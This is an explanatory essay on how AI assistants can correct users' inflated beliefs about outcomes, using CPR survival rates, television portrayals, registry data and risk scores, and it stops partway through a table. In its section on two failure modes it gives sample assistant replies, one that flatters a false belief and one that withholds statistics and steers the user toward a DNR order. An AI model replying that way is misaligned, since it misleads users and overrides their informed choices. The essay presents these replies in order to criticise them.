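# How AI assistants should correct users' badly miscalibrated beliefs about outcomes

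## What does it mean to be badly wrong about the odds?

People who face a serious decision usually have some idea of how likely each outcome is, and that idea can be far from the truth. A patient may think a treatment cures most people when it cures few. A founder may think new restaurants rarely close. Doctors have dealt with such beliefs for decades, especially when they talk with patients about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and related measures that staff use after a heart stops. AI assistants now face the same problem because people mention their assumptions when they ask for help with medical forms and business plans.

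Suppose a 74-year-old woman is filling in an advance directive, the legal document that tells doctors what care she would accept or refuse if she couldn't speak for herself. She asks an assistant to word her request for CPR and says that it usually brings people back. She doesn't mention her health.

The task is easy and legitimate. *Advance care directives*, from the US government's patient health site MedlinePlus, explains that a directive can state the treatment a person wants as well as the treatment she refuses. But her sentence will probably change little in an emergency, because a person who wants CPR does not have to do anything to get it, according to MedlinePlus' *Do-not-resuscitate order*. The sentence would matter later, when a daughter or a doctor reads it while she is unconscious. They would learn what she wanted but could not know what she believed when she wrote it. The assistant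 should therefore pay more attention to her passing remark than to the wording.

### A belief, a hope and a value

The remark contains a factual belief about how often CPR works, which anyone can check by counting. *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 20% of patients who have a cardiac arrest in hospital survive to discharge, meaning they leave hospital alive, and that 40% of the survivors have substantial neurological deficits. "Brings people back" could also mean that the heart starts again for a time, though the patient may still die before leaving hospital. Most people who use the phrase presumably mean that the patient goes home, and in that sense "usually" is wrong by a wide margin.

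The woman hopes that CPR would work for *her*, and a hope needs much less support from the odds than a prediction does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) sets out what philosophers call the standard account, that to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible. The philosopher J. P. Day required only that the person give the outcome some probability, however small. An optimist goes further and thinks the outcome more likely than not. The woman is an optimist about CPR. If she knew the true figure, she could still hope, but she would have no grounds for optimism.

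It is less certain whether she would go on hoping. Critics of the standard account point out that two people can want the same outcome and give it the same probability, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Andrew Chignell explains that the hopeful person focuses on the outcome as possible, while the despairing person focuses on it as improbable. If he is right, how someone tells her the number could matter as well as the number itself. Some philosophers also hold that hope is rational only above a certain probability, in which case a low enough figure would count against the hope too.

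A patient also places a value on survival and on the state in which she would survive. *Do You Want Everything Done?* (Steinberg and Pope, 2019) discusses a 63-year-old woman who came into hospital with internal bleeding and told a doctor in training that she would not want to be kept alive on machines. He took this as a refusal of all resuscitation. In a longer conversation the next day, she explained that she did not want chest compressions, having seen her husband receive them when he died. She would accept a ventilator for a short time if the cause was reversible, but not for a long one. Survival statistics could not show that she was mistaken in these preferences.

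The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses the example of a man who jumps from a window to distinguish mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. He is mistaken about a fact if he jumps because he believes he will float to the ground, but if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, any mistake he has made is about values.

A person's values set her decision threshold, the chance of success above which she would choose an option. Suppose the 74-year-old counts survival as a gain of size B and a failed attempt, with its broken ribs and crowd of strangers, as a loss of size C. If p is the chance that CPR succeeds, the attempt is worth it to her when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). (This ignores survival with brain damage, which she might count as a gain or a loss.) If survival matters to her nineteen times as much as the harm of a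 failed attempt, her threshold is 1 in 20, so learning that the chance is 15 in 100 rather than 75 should not change her request. If the ratio is only two to one, her threshold is 1 in 3, and the same news should reverse her choice.

She may therefore be badly mistaken about CPR and still be asking for the right thing.

### Base rates, and the groups behind them

A base rate is how often an outcome happens in a defined group of similar cases. If 100 hospital patients have a cardiac arrest and 18 leave hospital alive, the base rate of survival to discharge is 18%. The group is called the reference class, and everyone belongs to many such groups. Steinberg and Pope give a survival rate below 20% for hospital patients of all ages and states of health, and below 5% for those who are seriously ill or frail. No one can tell from the woman's age, 74, which figure is closer to her own chance.

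Calibration is the match between how likely someone thinks outcomes are and how often they happen. In *Well-calibrated probabilities*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the usual example that things to which a well-calibrated person assigns 70% happen around 70% of the time. Testing calibration takes many cases, because one patient's survival or death can't show whether CPR usually works. But someone who gave each of 100 CPR patients a 75% chance of leaving hospital alive would expect 75 survivors and find 18, an error of 57 percentage points. Someone who said 25% would be off by seven points, which seldom changes anyone's decision.

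This suggests we can call a person badly wrong when the chance she believes in and the real chance lie on opposite sides of a threshold that a sensible person might hold. With CPR, any threshold between 18 and 75 in 100 separates the two.

A prior is what a person believes about the odds before hearing new evidence. Suppose the woman has never seen a real resuscitation but has watched 40 on television, and the patient woke up in 30 of them. Then 75 in 100 is an accurate summary of everything she has seen. She has a fiction-shaped prior, meaning one learned mainly from films, television or other stories.

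Now she hears about the 100 real patients, 18 of whom survived. If she adds them to the television cases, she gets 48 survivors out of 140, or about 34 in 100, still nearly double the true rate. If she throws out the television cases because scriptwriters chose the endings, she gets 18 in 100. Her original mistake was using the wrong reference class, which led to the wrong number. Telling her the right number without explaining why the television cases don't count may correct only part of the error.

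A similar mistake occurred in the history of CPR, when a technique tested mainly on one group of patients was extended to others. *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Georgiou and Georgiou, 2019) traces modern practice to a 1960 article by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on compressing the heart without opening the chest. Most of the patients in that article had arrested suddenly from complications of anaesthesia during surgery, with staff already present. In 1965 one of its authors warned that resuscitating a dying patient with irreparable damage to a vital organ had no medical or moral justification. Training spread anyway, and Seattle, which began teaching volunteers in 1972, had trained an estimated 100,000 people within a few years. Instructors generally spent little time on who would benefit. Georgiou and Georgiou, who object to CPR as the default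 for hospital patients, argue that the public came to see it as a cure-all.

### The vocabulary of the form

CPR can involve more than most people picture. MedlinePlus lists mouth-to-mouth breathing, chest compressions, electric shocks, breathing tubes, and medicines. A patient's code status is the recorded decision on whether she should receive CPR. "Full code" means she should, and it is the default in American hospitals unless another decision is written down. Georgiou and Georgiou point out that CPR is the only medical procedure that doctors there need a patient's consent to withhold.

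A DNR (do-not-resuscitate) order is the recorded decision against CPR. According to MedlinePlus, it covers only CPR and does not affect pain relief, other medicines or nutrition, and the patient can change her mind at any time. But in the Swiss hospitals where Becker and colleagues ran their trial, a patient who chose DNR refused CPR, mechanical ventilation and intensive care in the event of a cardiac arrest. Doctors asked separately about ventilators and intensive care for other emergencies. An assistant therefore needs to know where the woman lives to explain what a DNR order would commit her to.

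Her advance directive may also consist of more than one document. A living will states what care she does and does not want, but MedlinePlus explains that she needs a separate health care power of attorney to name someone to decide for her. A person who decides for a patient who cannot is called a surrogate. Steinberg and Pope consider naming one the most important part of planning ahead, because written instructions cannot cover every situation.

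In shared decision-making, the clinician brings evidence, the patient brings values, and they choose together. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells clinicians to clarify what a person hopes to gain from a treatment, discuss any misconceptions, and accept that the person may weigh the risks and benefits differently than they do. For the 74-year-old, this would mean asking what she hopes for, correcting her mistaken belief, and letting her decide how much the possible outcomes matter to her.

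Clinicians often use a decision aid for this, which is a leaflet, video or tool that sets out the options, their likely outcomes and questions about values. NICE adds that an aid does not recommend one option over another. Becker and colleagues used an aid that showed a patient undergoing CPR, a patient on a ventilator in intensive care, and a graph of realistic outcomes.

### Two ways to fail her

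Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic reply to the woman might be: "Of course. You could write, 'If my heart stops, I want CPR.' It's a wise choice, and you're right that it saves most people." This gives her the sound wording she asked for, but it also supports her false belief that CPR saves most people.

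Paternalism is overriding or managing a person's choice, or what she knows, for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because the interferer believes it will do her good. It counts lying and withholding information she has a right to among the clear cases. A paternalistic reply might be: "At your age, a DNR order may be kinder. The statistics can be upsetting, so I'll leave them out, but I can help you word a request for comfort care." This assistant has noticed the problem with the user's belief, but it withholds the statistics she needs to deal with the problem herself and steers her towards a choice she might reject even if she knew them.

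The failures are opposite in direction, but an assistant can commit both in a single reply. Suppose a user believes that CPR usually works, and an assistant that knows the true rate agrees so as not to frighten her. It has agreed with her at the expense of accuracy and withheld the true rate for her own comfort. Doctors have long done the same. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a physician who falsely tells a widow that her husband died instantly. It is an open question whether an assistant has the kind of motives the philosophical definition requires, but readers can still see whether its reply left out something the user needed.

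### Why CPR is the test case

The CPR example is not a guide to correcting beliefs when nobody has counted comparable cases, or when a person's own effort changes the odds, as a founder's does. Evidence about doctors talking with patients is also not enough to establish how people respond to the same words from software.

Within those limits, it is an unusually good case to learn from. The outcome can be counted, since a patient either leaves hospital alive or does not. Researchers have also run trials of what happens when people hear the figures. Becker and colleagues randomly assigned 206 residents, who cared for 2,663 patients, either to training in shared decision-making with a decision aid or to a general communication workshop. There is much more evidence on decision aids as a whole. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review,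 pooled 209 studies with 107,698 participants and found that people who used an aid were nearly twice as likely to perceive the risks accurately as people who had usual care.

BMJ Group's *Doctors should discuss CPR to clarify and inform patients before they consent* describes a 2016 survey of 500 adults in the waiting area of a Californian emergency department. At least half of them put the success rate of CPR above 75% in every situation. Television was the main source of information for about 95% of them, so the belief plausibly comes from fiction.

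## How wrong are people about CPR, and is television to blame?

The visitors in the Californian waiting area were more optimistic about CPR than most people, but researchers elsewhere have usually found that people overestimate its success too. In 2007 Lauris Kaldjian and colleagues at the University of Iowa interviewed 135 patients within two days of their being admitted to hospital. According to *JME*, a Cardiovascular Business news report on the team's paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, the patients on average put the chance of leaving hospital alive after CPR at 60%, when the true figure was about 18%. Roughly three in four thought they knew what CPR involves, but only 59% knew that it includes chest compressions, 27% knew that hospital staff use a defibrillator to shock the heart, and 7% knew that staff would put a tube down the patient's windpipe and connect it to a breathing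 machine.

People are just as hopeful about strangers. *The public's unrealistic expectations about CPR* (2018), a post by a doctor who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, describes a survey in which 1,000 adults read about three patients: a 54-year-old who had a heart attack at home, an 80-year-old whose heart stopped in hospital after surgery, and an injured 8-year-old. They put the chance that CPR would succeed at 57% to 72%, a narrow range for such different patients.

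Older adults are the people most likely to be filling in a form about CPR, and a Swiss team surveyed 1,469 of them, all aged 58 or over. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, report how likely these people thought a 70-year-old would be to survive to discharge after CPR outside a hospital. The real rate in Switzerland is below 8%, so the right answer was the lowest of the four ranges on offer, 0–25%. Only 9.3% chose it. People picking at random would have been right 25% of the time, so ignorance of the figure can't be the whole explanation. Most respondents had a definite belief, and it was false. (The lowest range also carried the label "very unlikely", and Meier and colleagues accept that mixing words with numbers could have confused some people.)

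*Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations* (Amacher, Gross and colleagues, 2024) reports how many patients 1,044 members of the Swiss public thought survive a cardiac arrest well enough to live independently. Their average guesses were 62.9% for arrests outside hospital and 41.6% for arrests in hospital, compared with American figures of 8.5% and 18.0%. They also wrongly expected patients to do better after arrests outside hospital.

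Not every survey found beliefs this inaccurate. In *Knowledge and attitudes to cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR)*, a survey in southern Sweden, 26% of respondents who didn't work in healthcare estimated thirty-day survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital at 5–10%, while 36% said 30% and 37% said 50%. White, Molokhia and colleagues (2016), in *Public and clinical staff perceptions and knowledge of CPR*, asked 276 staff and members of the public in south-east London about *initial* survival, meaning that the patient lives through the resuscitation itself. The public's estimates were closer than the staff's to the national figure of 45.6%. At one hospital, 55% of patients initially survived, and every doctor underestimated the rate.

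The London result suggests that some people who say CPR "works" are roughly right about how often it restarts a heart, but wrongly assume that the patient then goes home. An assistant would need to correct that assumption, because giving only a lower number could leave the user unsure which outcome it describes.

Meier and colleagues also looked at whether people who misjudge CPR survival make different choices about it. About 65% of their respondents wanted CPR if their own heart stopped. Those who chose the right survival range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it, after adjustment for age, health, education and other characteristics. Most of the difference came from people who put survival above 50%. Respondents who chose 26–50% were also too optimistic, but their preferences did not differ reliably from those of people who chose correctly. This is roughly what we'd expect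 if many people have a decision threshold near the middle of the scale. But people who badly want to live may also talk themselves into believing that CPR works. We can't separate the two explanations with a survey; we need trials in which some people are told the true odds and others aren't.

### What happens on screen

In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television*, Diem, Lantos and Tulsky (1996) counted how often television patients survived CPR, and later researchers still use their count for comparison. They watched every episode of the hospital dramas *ER* and *Chicago Hope* from the 1994–95 season, along with 50 episodes of *Rescue 911*, which re-enacted real emergencies. Across the 97 episodes they found 60 uses of CPR. They report that 75% of the patients survived the arrest (though their results give 46 of 60, which is 77%) and that 67% appeared to survive to discharge. The highest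 rates they could find in the medical literature were 40% for surviving the arrest and 30% for surviving to discharge.

The 67% survival figure assumes that 18 *ER* patients survived, although their stories stopped at the emergency department. Diem and colleagues counted them as survivors because the doctors on screen treated the resuscitation as a success. Only 22 of the 60 patients, or 37%, clearly left hospital, and 18 of those 22 came from *Rescue 911*, whose producers deliberately chose successful rescues. In the two fictional dramas, 4 of 42 patients clearly went home. Counting the 18 *ER* patients as survivors raises that to 22 of 42, or about half. Viewers probably do count them, since a patient who revives and drops out of the story seems to have recovered.

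Later American counts were close to that half. Jaclyn Portanova, Susan Enguídanos and colleagues at the USC Davis School of Gerontology analysed 46 depictions of CPR in *Grey's Anatomy* and *House*. The school reported in 2015 that nearly 70% of the patients survived at first, compared with a real rate of less than 37%, and that half recovered enough to leave hospital, compared with about 13% of real patients.

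*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* (Padrao, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) found 59 cardiac arrests in 115 episodes of three series. On screen, 43.3% of patients who arrested in hospital survived, compared with 17.4% in a Brazilian study of real patients. The gap is partly due to measurement, because the researchers judged fictional patients' survival at the end of the episode, while real patients can die weeks later. But viewers judge survival at that point too. All but one of the 26 fictional survivors had good brain function.

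Survival after CPR is not much lower in *The Pitt*, a recent American drama that critics praise for its realism. In *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in "The Pitt"*, Kulyk, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) found 16 patients who needed resuscitation in the show's first 30 episodes. The outcome was clear for 13 of them, and 6 of those left hospital alive.

Other programmes show lower survival. Kulyk and colleagues list an earlier study of *ER* in which the heart restarted in 38% of 136 resuscitations and only 7 patients were known to have left hospital. In the *Star Trek* series, the heart restarted in 11 of 96. Zhou and Feng (2026), in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas*, found 39 uses of CPR in 159 episodes, and 20 of the patients survived at first. The 35% they report for long-term survival is 7 of those 20. The same 7 are 18% of all 39 patients, which is within the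 9.1% to 20.1% they quote for real Chinese hospitals. The true share on screen could be as high as a third, because six patients' stories had no clear ending.

Television is also more accurate about how often hearts restart than these comparisons suggest. Published rates of immediate survival vary widely, and Kulyk and colleagues include a large American registry in which the heart restarted in 71% of cardiac arrests in hospital, though only 22% of patients went home. *Grey's Anatomy* and *House* show hearts restarting about as often as in that registry, but far more patients going home.

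The patients are also unusual. Diem and colleagues classed 65% of the television patients they studied as children, teenagers or young adults, and injuries such as gunshot wounds and near-drowning caused most of the arrests. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* (Bitter, Patel and Hinyard, 2021) found 106 resuscitation attempts in two seasons of three American dramas, and only 6 of the patients were 65 or over. Among characters whose arrest had a medical cause, 32% survived in good neurological condition, 4.6 times the rate in an American registry. That ratio is probably too high, because the registry covers arrests outside hospital, where survival is lower, while many of the characters collapsed in front of a medical team.

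Diem and colleagues admit that comparing survival rates between such different groups of patients is hard. A young man pulled from a lake may have a better chance than the average hospital patient. But an 85-year-old with advanced cancer, to use their example, would be wrong to treat his odds as hers. A drama could show the correct survival rate for every kind of patient and still mislead her by showing few patients like her.

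Ore Fawole, Beth Hoffman and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh recently studied how television portrays collapses outside hospital, where the rescuer is usually a passer-by or a relative. According to HealthDay's *TV Programs Mischaracterize Who Likely Needs CPR and Where* (2026), they identified 169 episodes of scripted American television released after 2008, the year the American Heart Association endorsed hands-only CPR. In hands-only CPR, the rescuer calls an ambulance and pushes on the chest without giving breaths. A layperson performed CPR in 54 of the episodes and followed these steps correctly in 16 of the 54, or 29.6%. (The American Heart Association's *TV depictions of Hands-Only CPR are often misleading* (2026) wrongly gives 29.6% as a share of all 169.) The rescuer also gave breaths in nearly half of the 54 and checked for a pulse in 43%.

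More than half of the people who received hands-only CPR on screen were under 40, while the average age in real life is 62. About 20% of the fictional arrests happened at home, compared with more than 80% of real ones. Fawole worries that viewers who associate cardiac arrest with young people in public places may not think CPR training is relevant to them (University of Pittsburgh, *What TV Gets Wrong About CPR*, 2026).

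### Does watching cause the belief?

Many television dramas exaggerate how often people survive after CPR, and the public overestimates it too. Television may not be the cause, since scriptwriters and viewers could have picked up the same optimism from somewhere else.

People's reports that they learned about CPR from television are fairly weak evidence that television is to blame for their mistakes. Nearly all the Californian respondents named television, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. In a survey that Diem and colleagues cite, 92% of patients over 62 had learned about CPR from television, but 82% had also learned about it from newspapers and 72% from books. People can also be wrong about where they learned something.

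Psychologists have shown in the laboratory that readers pick up false information from stories. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) gave people short stories in which characters made true and false claims about the world, then tested their general knowledge. These readers gave the false answers from the stories more often than people who had read versions without those errors, even when the errors contradicted fairly well-known facts. Many also came to believe they had known the answers before the experiment.

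Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to stop readers from absorbing errors in stories. Warning them that the stories might contain errors did not reduce the effect. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error helped, but they still absorbed some of the errors. In the survey that Skeptical Scalpel describes, 71% of respondents regularly watched medical dramas, but only 12% called them a reliable source of health information. Given Marsh and Fazio's results, viewers who distrust these dramas may still absorb what they see in them.

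The story readers saw a specific false statement and repeated it soon afterwards, but characters in hospital dramas rarely state a survival rate for CPR. Viewers would have to form an impression of one from many scenes over several years. Cultivation theory describes this slower process. As Bitter and colleagues explain it, repeated exposure to rare events in the media makes them seem normal, and people then overestimate how often they happen.

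Several surveys fit the theory. Bitter and colleagues cite one in which high school students who watched medical dramas overestimated survival after CPR. In another, patients who watched educational programmes made more accurate estimates than patients who relied on dramas, newspapers or the internet. Zhou and Feng write that weekly viewers of medical dramas gave the highest estimates of survival and non-viewers the lowest.

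A gradient like this would appear if watching raised people's estimates, but it could have other causes. People who already have great faith in medicine may enjoy programmes about heroic doctors. Regular viewers may also differ in age, education or experience of illness. To rule these out, researchers would need to randomly assign what people watch, and they don't seem to have done this for CPR. In 2022, Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 165 studies of health content in scripted television and concluded that it can change viewers' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. But Hoffman writes in *The healing power of televised resuscitation*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the team had found no studies of how seeing CPR on screen affects viewers.

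Experiments on other subjects suggest that television could have an effect. In one that Bitter and colleagues describe, researchers changed the voiceover in a television clip about cervical cancer screening and randomly assigned female students to different versions. Those who heard that screening was easy to get were more likely to say they would go. But the experiment measured intentions after a single clip, so we can learn little from it about how people estimate odds.

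Researchers could test television's effect directly by randomly assigning people to watch a season of ordinary hospital drama or a season in which most resuscitations fail, then asking them a month later how often CPR works. It is reasonable to think that television contributes to the public's optimism, but nobody can say how much until someone runs such a test.

### Where else the optimism could come from

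CPR courses are an obvious possible source of these overestimates. In the Californian survey, 64% of respondents had taken one, according to BMJ Group, and 53% had performed or witnessed CPR. Their experience of healthcare made no difference to their estimates. Instructors seldom dwell on who benefits, according to Georgiou and Georgiou, and campaigners tend to describe the benefit in relative terms. The American Heart Association says that immediate CPR can double or triple survival, which sounds like a very good chance to someone who doesn't know the survival rate without it. If that rate is 4 in 100, tripling it means that 12 survive and 88 die.

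News coverage favours survivors too. When the American football player Damar Hamlin had a cardiac arrest during a televised game in January 2023, millions of people saw medical staff resuscitate him and later learned that he had fully recovered. His case was unrepresentative because he was a professional athlete with a medical team a few yards away. *Rescue 911* had the same bias. The word "miracle" came up in 10 of its 18 CPR stories, often after doctors had given the patient little hope. In one, a man struck by lightning recovered after 30 minutes without a heartbeat, and his doctor credited the man's wife for refusing to give up. Someone who remembers that true story has a reason to distrust the next doctor who tells her the chance of survival is low.

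People may also be optimistic about themselves. This could influence what they choose, but it doesn't explain most of the survey results. Meier and colleagues asked respondents about a typical 70-year-old, and the adults in Skeptical Scalpel's account judged three strangers. Both groups were far too hopeful about other people.

Some of the apparent optimism may come from guessing rather than false beliefs. People who have no idea how often CPR works may say something near 50% when asked for a number, which is well above the true rate. This could account for much of the 41.6% that the Swiss public gave for arrests in hospital, but it is a poor explanation for the Californians who said more than 75%.

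Health professionals also overestimate survival after CPR, which is hard to blame on television. Amacher and colleagues surveyed 1,803 Swiss paramedics, nurses and doctors who work in emergency care, intensive care or anaesthesia, about two-thirds of whom had taken part in 21 to 50 resuscitations. Nearly half overestimated survival after cardiac arrests in hospital by more than five percentage points. The nurses' average guess was 39.4%, almost the same as the public's. A likely reason is that staff who restart a heart often hand the patient over to another team and never learn what happened next. If so, they see real resuscitations but, like viewers of *ER*, miss the later outcome. The professionals did much better on arrests outside hospital, guessing 12.6% on average compared with the public's 62.9%, so experience clearly reduces some of the error.

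An assistant therefore shouldn't tell the 74-year-old with the advance directive that she has been watching too much television. She may have got her figure from a first-aid course or a neighbour who survived. The assistant would do better to ask what she has seen or heard about CPR.

### When an exaggerated belief does some good

Hopeful CPR scenes may also save lives. In the episodes that Fawole and colleagues analysed, 58% of people who collapsed outside hospital received CPR from a layperson, compared with about 40% in real life. Hoffman suggests that seeing this so often could motivate viewers to act, and mentions a 12-year-old boy who saved someone in 2023 with a technique he had seen on *Stranger Things*. The evidence for this benefit consists mainly of stories like his, and is as weak as the evidence for harm.

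Still, the argument makes sense, because a bystander and a patient planning ahead face different decisions. A person in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without help. Unless a bystander knows the person has refused CPR, they should start compressions whether the chance of success is 75% or 8%, so overestimating it does no harm and may reduce hesitation. For the woman with the directive, who is deciding whether she wants CPR, the same error could change her decision.

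This makes it hard to say what television producers should do. Zhou and Feng propose a notice before each episode, repeated as a subtitle during CPR scenes, warning that the techniques and outcomes may not reflect real medical practice. Marsh and Fazio's readers got a similar warning and still absorbed the errors. John Lantos, one of the three researchers who made the 1996 count, argues that nobody should expect television to change, because viewers want to be frightened and then relieved. If he is right, people will keep facing decisions about CPR with inflated expectations, and whoever helps them decide will have to correct those expectations.

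## Which number applies to this person, and how sure can anyone be of it?

Anyone who corrects an inflated belief about CPR needs a better figure to replace it. Published survival rates range from under 2% to over 50%, depending on who the patients were, where their hearts stopped and what the researchers counted as success.

### The latest counts

The newest American figures for cardiac arrests outside hospital come from the Cardiac Arrest Registry to Enhance Survival (CARES, 2026). In 2025, emergency crews in the registry tried to resuscitate 140,144 people whose hearts had stopped for reasons other than injury, and 10.5% of them left hospital alive.

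| US arrests outside hospital, 2025 (%) | Share of all arrests | Heart restarted | Left hospital alive | Left with good brain function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 22.7 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| At home | 71.5 | 21.6 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| In a nursing home | 11.1 | 16.3 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| In a public place | 17.5 | 31.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 |
| Nobody saw it happen | 49.5 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| A bystander saw it happen | 37.9 | 31.2 | 16.1 | 13.0 |
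| Shockable rhythm | 18.4 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 25.2 |
| Non-shockable rhythm | 81.6 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

In a shockable rhythm, the heart quivers or races instead of pumping, and a defibrillator can reset it. When help arrives, most patients instead have no electrical activity in the heart, or have electrical activity but no pulse, and a shock can't help them.

European survival rates are a little lower on average and vary widely. *European registry of cardiac arrest study THREE (EuReCa-THREE)* (Gräsner, Wnent and colleagues, 2025) followed 32,033 people treated by ambulance crews in 28 countries in autumn 2022. Overall, 7.5% survived, but the rate ranged from 3.1% to 35.0%. *Epidemiology of cardiac arrest Guidelines* (Smith, Skellett and colleagues, 2025) reports that 9.5% of patients in England and 9.6% in Scotland were alive after thirty days.

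Patients whose hearts stop in hospital are more likely to survive, since staff are close by. The American Heart Association's *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and ECC Science Treatment* reports that 23.6% of these patients in American hospitals survived to discharge in 2023. Smith and colleagues report 25.8% for British hospitals in 2023–24. The 18% or "less than 20%" that many papers on CPR still quote is therefore too low for these two countries today.

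Better treatment may explain part of the improvement in survival, but British doctors may also be attempting CPR on fewer people who were likely to die anyway. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* reports average survival of 18% in British hospitals between 2010 and 2020, and 160 arrests per 100,000 patients in 2011–13. By 2023–24, there were about 90 arrests per 100,000 admissions. A patient who has a DNR order and dies without CPR generally doesn't appear in these counts, so the survival rate can rise even if nobody's chance of survival has changed.

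Ambulance crews also choose whom to treat. British ambulance services hear of about 115,000 cardiac arrests a year and attempt resuscitation in about 43,000. The survival rate among those 43,000 is the right figure for someone deciding whether she wants CPR, but it would be far too high for someone who asked how many people survive a cardiac arrest.

The right number depends on the outcome as much as on the group. In British hospitals, the heart restarted for more than 20 minutes in 52.1% of cardiac arrest patients, about twice the share who went home. Counting only survivors with good brain function lowers the figure further, especially for frail people. Among Americans who survived an arrest in a public place, 87% left hospital with good brain function, compared with 43% of survivors from nursing homes.

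Figures for brain function after cardiac arrest in hospital are harder to establish. *Factors associated with good neurological outcomes in survivors of in-hospital cardiac arrest* cites registries in which 7% to 15% of patients had a good neurological outcome. In *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores for in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Karim, Piscator and colleagues (2026) found that 28% of patients in three Swedish hospitals had a good neurological outcome, after excluding those who already had a DNR order. Britain doesn't routinely collect this information.

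Survival rates also depend partly on what doctors predict. *Management and prevention of in-hospital cardiac arrest* attributes most deaths after a heart restarts in hospital to doctors withdrawing life support because they expected poor neurological recovery. Smith and colleagues describe 28,438 British patients who reached intensive care between 2010 and 2017 after an arrest elsewhere. Doctors withdrew life support from 37.9% of them, in most cases within three days. Many of these patients would presumably have died anyway, or survived in a state they would have hated. But if some would have recovered, their deaths lower the survival rate and make later pessimistic predictions look correct.

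### Choosing the group

When American bystanders applied a public defibrillator in 2025, 15.5% of the patients left hospital alive. Outside nursing homes and other healthcare facilities, 32.9% did. Nearly three-quarters of the cases happened in those facilities, where patients tend to be frailer.

Both figures are correct, but it is hard to decide which group a particular person belongs with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrower groups can match the person more closely, but they contain fewer people, so chance affects their rates more. The overall American rate is based on so many people that chance alone would rarely move it by more than a fifth of a percentage point. *Clinical Outcomes and Applicability of Emergency Department Termination-of-Resuscitation Rules in Super-Elderly Patients* divides 1,234 patients by age. Of those under 65, 8.6% had good brain function,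 compared with 1.3% of those aged 65 to 79, or five people out of 373.

The 74-year-old filling in her advance directive belongs to that age group. But only 6.5% of all the patients in the study left hospital alive, so the hospitals had worse results than American ones in general. She could use a figure for people her age from those hospitals or a figure for people of all ages in her own country, and statistics alone can't tell her which is better. (The American patients had a median age of 67, CARES reports, so she isn't far from typical.)

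Survival after cardiac arrest differs between health systems even among patients with the same type of heart rhythm. *Emergency total extracorporeal life support versus standard advanced cardiac life support* cites a 2025 international survey in which survival ranged from 11.7% to 47.4% among patients who had a shockable rhythm and collapsed in front of a bystander.

It helps to base the estimate only on what the person can know when she decides. In the American registry, 13.3% of patients had a shockable rhythm and a witnessed cardiac arrest. Of these patients, 34.2% survived, and they made up 43% of all survivors. Among everyone else, 6.9% survived. The overall survival rate of 10.5% describes neither group well, but it may still be the right figure for a woman filling in a form, because she can't know what rhythm she will have or whether anyone will see her arrest.

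She does know her age, her health and where she lives. If she lives in a nursing home, 4.5% is a better starting point than 10.5%. If she lives at home and thinks an arrest there is as likely as one in hospital, she could use the midpoint of the American rates for the two places, about 16%.

The right group can change later. Suppose her heart stops at home, an ambulance takes her to hospital, and her daughter asks about her chances. CARES reports that 36.9% of patients who reached hospital survived to discharge if their hearts had restarted before they arrived, and 6.3% if they hadn't. The figure the daughter remembers from the day of the form would now be either too low or too high.

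### Two women of 74

For patients already in hospital, doctors can combine several characteristics into a score. Mark Ebell and colleagues published one, the Good Outcome Following Attempted Resuscitation (GO-FAR) score, in 2013, using records of 51,240 arrests in American hospitals. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* explains that it was meant to identify, before any arrest, patients at high risk of a poor outcome, so that they and their doctors could discuss a DNR order. The score estimates the chance of leaving hospital with little or no brain damage, a stricter standard than the American registry's "good brain function", which includes moderate disability.

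GO-FAR has 13 items, and a lower total means a better chance of a good outcome after attempted resuscitation. Anna and Ruth are imaginary women, both 74. Anna has come in with a heart attack, her mind is clear, and she has no other serious illness. Ruth has dementia, lives in a skilled nursing facility, and has come in with pneumonia, a bloodstream infection and failing kidneys. The points for each item come from Vera Health's *GO-FAR (Good Outcome Following Attempted Resuscitation) Score*, and Grand Valley State University's *PCN Cerebral Performance Category after Resuscitation Attempt (GO-FAR)* gives the same values for the items it lists.

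| Item | Points | Anna | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (0 under 70, rising to 11 at 85 or over) | 2 at age 74 | 2 | 2 |
| Brain function normal or nearly normal on admission | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Major injury | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acute stroke | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer that has spread, or blood cancer | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bloodstream infection | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Admission for a medical problem other than the heart | 7 | 0 | 7 |
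| Liver failure | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Admission from a skilled nursing facility | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Very low blood pressure or poor circulation in the four hours before the arrest | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidney failure or dialysis | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Breathing failure | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | −15 to 76 | **−13** | **27** |

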